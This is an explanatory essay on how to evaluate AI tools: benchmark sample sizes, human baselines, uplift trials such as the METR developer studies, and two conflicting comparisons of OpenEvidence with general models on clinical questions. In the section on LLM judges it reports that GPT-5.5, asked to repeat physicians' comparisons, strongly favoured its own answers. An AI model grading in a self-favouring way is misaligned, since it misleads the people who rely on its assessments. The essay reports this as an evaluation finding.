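Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example in which detecting a three-point gap takes 969. The example uses a variance of 1/9, but its assumptions give 1/12, so the answer should be about 730. The advice is still sensible, because many comparisons now depend on gaps smaller than three points. When questions are scarce, asking each one several times can partly compensate. Under the same assumptions, but with answers that vary between attempts, asking 198 questions ten times each instead of once lowers the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points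 to about 7.

### Detectable gains and gains worth paying for

With enough questions, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. On 100,000 complaints, a lead of half a percentage point could be five standard errors. But if a misdirected complaint costs a dollar to fix, that lead would save the company only half a cent per complaint.

The four-point lead would save about 4 cents per complaint, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 7.1 cents if the systems make similar mistakes. If the tool costs 10 cents more per complaint than the conventional program, the company should turn it down, even though the gain is statistically significant. At 3 cents more, the tool would probably save money, and the company might reasonably try it if the contract is easy to cancel.

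The savings also depend on whether the gain lasts. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested their agents' programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the starting code remained.

A higher score also doesn't always mean better results at the cutoff people use in practice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two of these programs, with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, for an imagined team that receives a million cases a month, 10,000 of which need action. If the team could review 20,000 cases, the program with the higher AUC would catch 1,351 of those that need action, and the program with the lower AUC would catch 1,287. If the team could review only 5,000, the program with the higher AUC would catch fewer, 562 compared with 603.

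## Comparing people who have the tool with people who do not

No clerk has used the complaint sorter in the tests so far. An evaluator can involve clerks in two ways. In a standalone comparison, the tool and the clerks sort the same complaints separately, and the evaluator compares their scores. In an uplift trial, the evaluator gives the tool to only some of the clerks and compares their results with those of the other clerks. Uplift is the change in people's results caused by access to a tool.

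A company needs the standalone comparison if it wants to replace its clerks with the tool, and the uplift trial if it wants to keep them and buy them the tool.

### Why a tool's own score does not predict how much it helps

Suppose the clerks sort 82% of complaints correctly on their own, and the tool sorts 78%. The tool could still help them. A clerk who sees its suggestion can keep it or change it, so the result depends on how often she keeps a right suggestion and how often she corrects a wrong one:

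share sorted correctly = 0.78 × (share of right suggestions kept) + 0.22 × (share of wrong suggestions corrected)

| | Right suggestions kept | Wrong suggestions corrected | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks without the tool | | | 82% |
| Tool alone | 100% | 0% | 78% |
| Clerks who check each suggestion | 97% | 50% | 87% |
| Clerks who rarely check | 99% | 10% | 79% |

The same tool raises careful clerks' accuracy by five points and lowers careless clerks' accuracy by three. A more accurate tool can even lead to worse results. If the vendor raised the tool's accuracy to 84% and the clerks stopped checking as a result, their accuracy would be 0.84 × 0.99 + 0.16 × 0.10, or about 85%, less than careful clerks managed with the weaker tool.

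*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites Bansal and colleagues' finding that making a system as accurate as possible on its own can lower the combined performance of the system and its user. People find it hard to predict when a very complex model will be wrong, so they trust it at the wrong moments.

How people use a tool also matters. In a study by Chen and Chan, non-experts came closer to expert quality in creative work when a language model commented on their writing. Experts did worse when the model wrote the main draft, because they stayed too close to its version. Nobody could have predicted either effect from a test of the model alone.

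Kulveit and colleagues suggest keeping standalone tests, which are fast and cheap, for screening systems, and saving trials with real participants for systems close to deployment.

### What a fair human comparator needs

In a standalone comparison the people are a baseline, and evaluators can weaken a human baseline as easily as a software one.

The expertise people need for a fair comparison depends on the claim being tested. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, because they want to measure how close AI systems are to general human ability. That sample would be wrong for judging a medical tool. For the complaint sorter, the company should test its experienced clerks, not temporary staff hired for the week.

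Participants also need enough time and a reason to try. A clerk who normally spends two minutes on a difficult letter shouldn't get only 20 seconds in the test. At work she may have to deal with an angry customer if she gets it wrong, but a participant who is paid a fixed fee per letter earns more per hour by rushing.

Deciding what information and resources each side should have is harder. Burnell and colleagues ask for identical conditions on both sides, including the instructions, any worked examples, the answer format and access to outside tools. But identical conditions can still favor a language model. It has already been trained on a great deal of medical writing, for example, so banning textbooks for everyone handicaps mainly the doctors. If the aim is to find out who would do the job better, the people should have the resources they normally have at work.

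Readers can judge these choices only if evaluators report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Under this standard, evaluators who use a human baseline have to state who the participants were, how they recruited them and got them to perform well, what the participants scored, and how the participants' test differed from the model's. Those without one have to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

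### Physicians against MAI-DxO

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system for diagnosing patients, shows how much a headline result can depend on what the system is compared with. It is a wrapper in which one language model plays five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one picks tests, one looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work.

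Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested an AI diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The system then asked questions and ordered tests, and a language model with the full case file supplied the findings. Another language model marked the final diagnosis as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis.

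Nori and colleagues put 21 physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, through the same process with no limit on time or tests. The physicians got 19.9% of the cases right on average, and the best got 41%. MAI-DxO, running OpenAI's o3 model, got 79.9% right at a lower estimated testing cost, and 85.5% in its most accurate setting.

The physicians saw the same opening summary as the system and used the same interface, but in other ways the test made them look worse than they would at work:

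- **Resources.** They could not use search engines, language models or any other source of medical information. The researchers had a good reason, since the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But real doctors look things up.
- **Expertise.** All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. They would normally refer patients like these to a specialist.
- **Incentives.** The researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible and did not tell them whether they were right. They spent 11.8 minutes on each case, and no patient depended on the answer.

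Another mismatch worked slightly against MAI-DxO. Its scores cover all 304 cases, while the physicians worked only on the 56 most recent, and AI systems tended to do better on those 56.

The version that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 dealt with the complaint about resources. It tested physicians with and without textbooks and online references, and added a set of more typical cases from an emergency department, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

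| Test | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, complex cases, no references | 19.9% | 79.9% | 4.0 |
| 2026, complex cases, no references | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
| 2026, complex cases, with references | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency department cases | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

References narrowed the 61-point gap by 14 points. News reports of the study gave different figures depending on which row they used. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) called the system more than twice as accurate as general physicians, while Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, led with 3.7 times.

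The remaining 47-point gap is too large for the lack of a textbook to explain, so MAI-DxO is much better than a lone generalist at these cases. Whether a lone generalist is the right comparator depends on where the patient is. A remote clinic may have nobody else, but in a large hospital a specialist or a team would take over. EconoTimes notes that the study did not include specialist teams. Nori and colleagues had themselves asked whether such a system should be compared with individual physicians or with a whole hospital-like team.

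The 2025 cases also included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. Generalists also could not earn credit for correctly sending such patients home.

Much of the lead over physicians comes from the underlying model. With a short, plain prompt, o3 alone scored 78.6% in the 2025 test. MAI-DxO without a spending limit raised that to 81.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. It more clearly reduced the estimated cost of tests, from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Even GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, scored 49.3% with the plain prompt, which is higher than the best physician's score. A hospital would therefore want to know how well a generalist does with an ordinary chatbot, which Nori and colleagues acknowledge physicians can use in real life.

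None of these scores measure how well physicians would do with MAI-DxO's help. They might accept its diagnosis when it is right and catch it when it is wrong, or they might do the opposite. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients talk to MAI-DxO and researchers compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. Using real patients instead of written cases is a big improvement, but the study will not answer this question either, because it still tests MAI-DxO and physicians separately.

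### A human baseline with an AI assistant

Unlike the physicians in Microsoft's study, the people in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), by Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, had access to AI. The benchmark tests whether a model can build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks suppliers' invoices against contracts. The builder has to interview a simulated customer, write the agent and submit it for testing on new data.

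Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. They competed against an automated builder that ran the same model with a limit of three hours.

| Task | Two human attempts | Automated builder, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
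| Reviewing documents for violations | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from sales records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

Across the seven tasks, people working with Opus 4.8 averaged about 0.58, and the automated builder, which was Opus 4.8 alone, averaged 0.54. No unaided person took part, so the gap measures what the person added to Opus 4.8. The scores don't show that Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at this work as an unaided person, though the term "human baseline" might suggest it.

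The people seem to have helped most by asking better questions. They drew out 83% of the customer's requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 on its own.

This is a sensible baseline for a company that already gives its engineers AI assistants and wonders whether it could do without the engineers. It can't show how much the assistants help, because that would take a group of engineers without assistants. Two attempts per task are also very few, as the gap between 0.43 and 0.66 on the document reviews shows. Srivastava and colleagues averaged only the automated builder's successful attempts, but every model they tested sometimes submitted an agent that did not run properly, and a company would have to count those failures.

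### A trial with three groups

An uplift trial randomly assigns people or tasks to work with or without the tool. If clerks could choose whether to use it, the keenest or most capable might choose it, and they would have sorted more complaints correctly anyway. With random assignment, any such differences between the groups at the start are due to chance.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a trial of this kind with 127 upper-level law students and six legal tasks, which included drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. The students worked in one of three ways:

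- with no AI
- with o1-preview, a general reasoning model from OpenAI
- with Vincent AI, a specialist legal product that retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them

Both AI tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work, and they appeared to keep the time savings that earlier studies had found with older models. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%. Students with o1-preview also produced deeper analysis, while those with Vincent AI introduced no more hallucinations, such as invented sources, than they would have without AI.

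If the trial had left out o1-preview, it would still have shown Vincent AI beating no AI by a wide margin, and Vincent AI's maker could have presented the whole margin as the benefit of a specialist legal product. The o1-preview group shows that students could get large gains from a general model too. A law firm deciding whether to pay for Vincent AI should therefore compare the Vincent AI group with the o1-preview group. On this evidence, the case for the specialist product rests more on trustworthy sources than on depth of analysis.

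The evaluator has to calculate the difference between the two tools directly. If one tool does significantly better than no AI and the other falls just short of significance, the two may still be equally good.

The middle group doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because Vincent AI also runs on a different model from o1-preview. Isolating it would require a fourth group using Vincent AI's own model without retrieval. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining retrieval with a reasoning model could bring larger gains than either alone, which is plausible, but comparing these three groups can't confirm it. Law students may also gain more than experienced lawyers would, or be worse at spotting a false citation. Both tools date from 2024, so a firm buying in late 2026 should copy the trial's design but not rely on its figures.

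### Choosing the control group when everyone has a chatbot

McCaslin and colleagues quote a definition of an uplift study that measures a model's effect relative to "status quo tools", with internet search as the example. For many office workers the status quo now includes a general chatbot. Suppose a trial of the complaint sorter gives these invented results:

| Group | Complaints sorted correctly per hour |
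|---|---|
| Clerks with no AI | 20 |
| Clerks with a general chatbot | 28 |
| Clerks with the vendor's tool | 30 |

The vendor can truthfully advertise a gain of 50%, but a company whose clerks already use a chatbot would gain 7%. If a company's customer privacy rules forbid chatbots but allow the vendor's tool, 50% is the right figure for that company. The control group should do whatever people would do if the company did not buy the tool.

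An AI-free group is still worth having, because it shows whether AI of any kind helps with the work. But a ban on AI is hard to enforce. If a quarter of the clerks in the AI-free group secretly use a chatbot on their phones and get its full benefit, the group's average rises to 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 28 = 22, and the tool's apparent gain falls from 50% to 36%. Dropping the clerks who broke the rule doesn't fix this, since they may differ from the rest in other ways. It's better to compare the groups as the lottery assigned them and report how many people in each group used which tools.

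The chatbot group needs as much help as the tool group. If the vendor trains the tool group for a day and the chatbot group gets only a login, part of the two-complaint difference comes from the training.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR's experiments with software developers faced a harder version of this problem. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the design with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together, these developers worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

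| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the later trial include zero, so each group's result is consistent with no effect. But METR called the data unreliable for a more serious reason when it published them in February 2026. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

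In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. All ten take 100 hours without AI and 80 hours with it (8 × 9.5 + 2 × 2), a saving of 20%. If she keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, even perfect randomisation of the other eight gives an estimated saving of 5%, which is far too low for her work as a whole.

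Other problems made the later trial harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to report how long the first task had taken. Some also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished work was not always comparable.

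METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it says the data are very weak evidence of how much faster. The 19% slowdown is therefore a finding about particular developers using the tools of early 2025. It is a misuse of that finding to quote it as the current effect of AI on programming, or to subtract one trial's result from the other's to get a rate of improvement.

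Each alternative design has drawbacks. METR could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing their own, but those tasks would be less like real work than the developers' own projects. It could assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would stop them from holding back individual tasks. But even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect with the same number of developers. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to accept the ban on AI.

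The complaint sorter would be easier to test. Clerks can't choose which letters arrive or hold any back, so the company can decide at random, as each letter comes in, whether the clerk sees a suggestion. But a clerk might learn from the suggestions and sort the other letters better too, which would hide part of the tool's benefit. The company could avoid this by assigning each clerk to see suggestions for every letter or for none, but it would then need many more clerks.

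### Speed, output and what the work is for

People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. In METR's first trial, the developers took longer with AI but believed they had been faster, misjudging its effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. A vendor's survey of satisfied users is therefore weak evidence of uplift, even if they all answer honestly.

Speed is also a doubtful measure of benefit when AI changes which tasks people choose. METR later surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the change in value were between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason for the gap is that people take on tasks because AI makes them quick. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once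 have taken a week. If she would never have built it without AI, she has not gained a week of useful work.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed tenfold gains on at least two questions. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may well have been the more enthusiastic ones.

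Measures of output can also mislead. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% and software releases by 30%. If both figures held for the same developers, the activity per release more than doubled. Some of the extra code may have made releases bigger or better, but some may have been unnecessary or may still be waiting for a person to review it. A study that counted only activity would have reported that productivity nearly tripled, while one that counted only releases would have reported a 30% gain. Counting releases also doesn't show whether anyone benefited, since a release does no good until somebody uses it.

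Part of such a gap arises because the tool speeds up only a small part of the work. Suppose a clerk takes two minutes to sort a complaint and colleagues in other departments take 38 minutes to resolve it. A tool that halves the sorting time doubles the number of complaints a clerk can sort in an hour, but it saves only one of the 40 minutes each complaint takes, or 2.5%. Unless the company also speeds up the second step, complaints will wait in the departments' queues instead of the clerks'.

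Customers care about how long they wait for an answer. Suppose the faster clerks now misdirect 21% of complaints, up from 18%, and each mistake delays the answer by a day. The average customer then waits 0.03 days longer, or about 43 minutes, while the company saves one minute of a clerk's time. A trial that recorded only complaints sorted per hour would show a large improvement and miss the added delay.

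## Specialist clinical tools against general models: two studies with opposite results

Physicians already use both general chatbots and specialist medical tools. In June 2026, two research teams reported blinded tests of which kind gives better answers. Both tested OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicians in one study scored Gemini higher, while those in the other preferred OpenEvidence. Both studies graded only the answers, so neither measured whether physicians do better work with a tool than without one.

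### General models ahead on three tests

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant from the publisher of a medical reference work. The journal *Nature Medicine* published the study on 12 June. It used three sets of questions:

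- 500 from MedQA, a public collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam
- 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's public collection of health conversations, which comes with lists of points to award
- 100 that clinicians had typed into the in-house GPT service of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, during routine care

The scores for the two public benchmarks come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

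| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | | | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models led on all three tests, but the MedQA result is weak evidence for some of them. Claude, for example, beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. The test on real queries provides the best evidence, because no model could have trained on them and physicians graded the answers.

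Twelve physicians scored those answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians graded each answer, for a total of 1,800 gradings. All 12 ranked the general models above the specialist tools. However, they did not flag significantly more harmful content or invented facts in any one system's answers than in another's. UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the queries, while OpenEvidence and the general models refused 1–3%.

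Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above Google's search results, was a useful addition to the comparison. Clinicians get it free by default, and it did about as well as the two specialist tools.

OpenEvidence's lowest mark was for clarity (2.84), and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The graders' written comments don't fit that conclusion very well. The researchers sorted 101 comments on low-scoring answers. For OpenEvidence, they counted 13 complaints about disorganisation, but also 15 about incomplete clinical content and 12 about missing safety-critical information, more than any other system received for safety-critical omissions. These counts are only a rough guide because the comments were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards.

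### OpenEvidence ahead on its own users' questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. 149 physicians saw pairs of unlabelled answers to questions from their own specialty and judged which was better on five criteria, giving 1,156 paired ratings.

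The main measure is the win difference:

win difference = share of comparisons won − share of comparisons lost

For example, physicians rated OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equal in the rest, a win difference of 30.3 points. The table gives each system's average win difference against the other three when physicians saw the answers without citations.

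| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence's 24.7-point lead on accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of 18.4 to 30.8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the lead measures which answers physicians preferred, not how many were correct. Many of the preferences were mild, and when Feng and colleagues counted only ratings of "much better", the lead fell to 9.6 points. The physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and rate them on all five criteria. That left little time to look anything up, so an error that a specialist wouldn't notice at a glance could easily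 have had no effect on the ratings.

The five criteria probably don't provide independent evidence either. In the main analysis, physicians judged source quality without seeing the citations, so they could rely only on sources named in the text. Some may have rated the answer they preferred higher on every criterion.

Answer length also had a large effect. Claude's accuracy win difference was 7.1 points when its answer was longer and −20.9 when it was shorter. GPT-5.5's answers were shorter 83.4% of the time, which probably explains part of its poor result. Length can't explain all of OpenEvidence's lead, because physicians preferred it on every criterion even when its answer was shorter.

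Some physicians may also have rated OpenEvidence higher because they recognised the style of a tool they use every day. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts, and they gave it an accuracy lead of 33.8 points. The lead was 22.6 points among graders without accounts, who still clearly preferred OpenEvidence.

### The two studies side by side

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
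|---|---|---|
| Source of real questions | NYU Langone's GPT service | OpenEvidence, in one week of June 2026 |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Date of OpenEvidence's answers | September 2025 (public benchmarks), February 2026 (real queries) | June 2026 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | By hand, in a browser | Through an API, a connection for software |
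| Access to general models | API | API |
| Web search for general models | On | On |
| Prompts for general models | Published with the study | The question, with little added |
| Answer length | Left as it was | Left as it was, then analysed |
| Graders | 12, with no known matching by specialty | 149, matched by specialty |
| Task for graders | Score one answer from 1 to 4 | Choose between two answers |
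| Ratings within one step of each other | 89–95%, on a four-point scale | 74–77%, on a five-point scale |
| Agreement corrected for chance | 0.10–0.20 (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.09–0.38 (weighted kappa) |
| Who collected the ratings | The research team | OpenEvidence, which also paid the graders |
| Participation | A panel of 12 | 149 of 12,000 physicians invited (1.2%) |
| Published data | Grading guide and sample questions | All questions, answers and ratings |

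The opposite results may be due mostly to where the questions came from. Each team took its real questions from users of the kind of system that won its comparison. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, says that he asks OpenEvidence for simple facts such as a drug dose and takes tricky cases to a general model. If other physicians do the same, the two sets contain different kinds of question, and each kind of system may be better at what its own users ask. The published sample of OpenEvidence questions includes short look-ups, such as the size that separates a pulmonary nodule from a mass. But half of the questions the researchers drew contained details of a patient, so the set is not all look-ups.

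The testing dates put the specialist tools at a disadvantage on the first study's public benchmarks. Vishwanath and colleagues originally tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. While revising the paper, they replaced these with models available in February 2026 but kept the specialist tools' MedQA and HealthBench answers from the previous autumn. The comparison on real queries doesn't have this problem, because the team tested every system on them in February.

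Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest on NYU Langone's queries but did worse than OpenEvidence on OpenEvidence's, so newer general models can't be the reason the results differ. The remaining possible causes are the questions, the graders, the prompts and changes in OpenEvidence itself. The company doesn't give its API a version number, so outsiders can't tell how much the product changed between February and June, or whether the API gave the same answers that physicians get in a browser.

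The general models may have been at a disadvantage in the second study. Feng and colleagues say their results show how these systems behave when a clinician uses them through an ordinary interface, but they used APIs, which can behave differently from the chat apps. They also acknowledge that better prompts might have improved the general models' answers. OpenEvidence's makers, by contrast, had tuned their product for clinicians.

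In both studies, two physicians who graded the same answer often gave it different scores, so agreement corrected for chance was low. The averages were more consistent. In the first study, each physician graded about 150 answers, or 25 from each system, and the physicians' rankings of the six systems agreed fairly well (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the second, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy stayed at about 25 points when the researchers resampled graders instead of questions.

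Blinding prevents graders from favoring a tool because of its name, but it doesn't correct for the 1.2% completion rate. The few who answered OpenEvidence's email may not be typical of American physicians, since they may have been unusually interested in AI or may like a particular style of answer. The first study's 12 graders are no more representative, and according to Feng and colleagues they all came from one institution.

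OpenEvidence also supplied the questions, ran the survey and sent the payments, steps that the academic authors could only plan. None of the authors is affiliated with the company, and they fixed the statistical analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. They also published the questions, answers and ratings, so a sceptic can put the same questions to the systems again and have other physicians grade the new answers.

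### Opposite results on HealthBench

Both teams also used questions from HealthBench, which should have removed the difference in where the questions came from. The results still disagreed:

| System | Score from LLM judges using rubrics | Accuracy win difference from physicians comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 62.6 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | −2.9 |
| GPT (5.2, then 5.5) | 88.0 | −8.0 |
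| Claude Opus (4.6, then 4.8) | 77.0 | −9.1 |

OpenEvidence was far behind the general models in the first study and ahead of them in the second. A physician comparing two answers can mark one down for being hard to use, even if it covers every point on a rubric. The two teams also drew different samples from HealthBench, and the second used only 187 questions, so OpenEvidence's accuracy lead in that study could be anywhere from 3.3 to 25.3 points.

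One possible explanation for the reversal is that the LLM judges were biased. In the first study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 decided by majority, and the answers they judged included their own. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, particularly on accuracy and clinical utility.

Four systems can be paired in six ways. Across the five criteria, GPT-5.5 put an average of 2.4 pairs in the same order as the physicians did, slightly fewer than the 3 expected from guessing. Claude averaged 3.8 and Gemini 4.4. A jury combining all three models averaged 2.8, which was worse than Claude or Gemini alone.

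However, these LLM judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so LLM judging alone probably doesn't explain OpenEvidence's low HealthBench score in the first study. The rubrics, the older version of OpenEvidence, and the way the researchers accessed it may each be partly responsible, but nobody has tested these factors one at a time.

Self-preference may also depend on the model and the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade medical answers against rubrics, and found no systematic preference for their own answers. But the models disagreed with physicians and with one another. On one set of diagnostic cases, GPT-5's scores were 15 points below the physicians'.

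### The peer reviewers' objections

*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' reports on the first study along with the authors' replies. The original manuscript had no physician graders and no private questions. GPT-4.1 was the only judge on HealthBench. OpenAI had made the judge, the benchmark and one of the leading systems in the test, GPT-5. One reviewer wrote that the study's problems "cannot be resolved through incremental revision alone".

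Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the 100 real queries, the 12 physicians and the panel of three LLM judges. The reviewer considered the panel an improvement but noted that competitors were still judging one another, and asked the authors to treat the physicians' grades as the main evidence. They agreed, and now call HealthBench supplementary. News reports that lead with the 25-point gap between GPT-5.2 and OpenEvidence on HealthBench therefore emphasize a result that the authors consider secondary.

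The same reviewer objected that the researchers had used the specialist tools in a browser and the general models through APIs, since the two routes can differ in hidden instructions, search and length limits. The researchers replied that the specialist tools had no public API, so their users have to use the browser, whereas hospitals can and often do reach general models through an API. This is a good defence if the study is advising a hospital that will build on an API, but a weaker one if the reader is a physician choosing between two websites.

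When the reviewer suggested matching the answers' length or format, the authors declined because a long or badly organised answer is a real fault in a product. That was the right choice for a comparison of products, but they could still have checked how much length affected the grades, as Feng and colleagues did.

Contamination was another concern, since MedQA and HealthBench are public and the general models may have trained on them. The other reviewer noted that such benchmarks partly measure how new a model is, which favours companies that release models often. The authors replied that the systems had fallen into the same two groups on the private queries. This makes contamination an unlikely explanation for the overall result, but it doesn't show how much contamination raised any particular MedQA score.

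In response to the reviewers, the authors also removed a comparison of clinical tools and general models as groups, which was based on two tools and three models, and a claim that the distinction between them might become artificial. They added a table of prices but did not measure response times or check citations, and they list both as future work. Leaving out citations is a serious gap, because references are one of the main things a specialist tool offers.

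### The companies' complaints

Both companies criticized the published study. According to Spichak, UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and said the study had no rigorous clinical standard to compare answers with. The objection about reproducibility is reasonable, because the researchers released their grading guide and some sample questions but not the full set. Patients' privacy may justify withholding some questions, but outsiders still can't check whether the full set favors one kind of system.

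OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Its co-founder Daniel Nadler accused the researchers of intellectual dishonesty for using MedQA and HealthBench after reviewers had warned about contamination. His criticism leaves out the real queries, which the researchers had added in response to that warning. Rodman and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, neither of whom took part in the study, told Spichak that the real queries were its most compelling part. Ghassemi added that overall ratings tend to favour general models because they write more fluently.

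Less than three months after the study appeared, OpenEvidence announced that its new Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). If contamination makes MedQA unfit for comparing general models with OpenEvidence, it also makes this score hard to interpret. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asks how people would have reacted if a tool praised for its exam score had done badly. They might have seen the result as a weakness to fix, or dismissed the exam as unlike real medicine.

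The company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the authors had asked for access to its API to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the NYU Langone researcher who responded for the team, said they stood by the results and had disclosed relevant interests as their institution and the journal required. He declined to comment further.

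Readers can't settle that argument from the public statements. If the allegation is true, the authors had an interest readers would want to know about, particularly since TechTarget reports that they recommend that hospitals develop their own models. That interest alone would not make the grades wrong, because the physicians didn't know whose answers they were grading. The same reasoning applies to the second study, whose authors disclose that OpenEvidence collected the data.

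### Later evidence

Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati later responded to the first study in *Nature Medicine*, in *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison* (2026). According to a summary by Zhao, Yang and colleagues in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), they question the study's conclusion because its benchmarks were too limited in scope. That objection applies most strongly to MedQA and HealthBench, but 100 queries from one hospital are also a narrow basis for a claim about medical AI in general.

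In July, OpenEvidence (2026) publicised a Stanford-Harvard study in which, according to the headline, physicians chose OpenEvidence over all other AI chatbots combined. Popularity is weak evidence of answer quality, especially for a service that is free to verified US clinicians.

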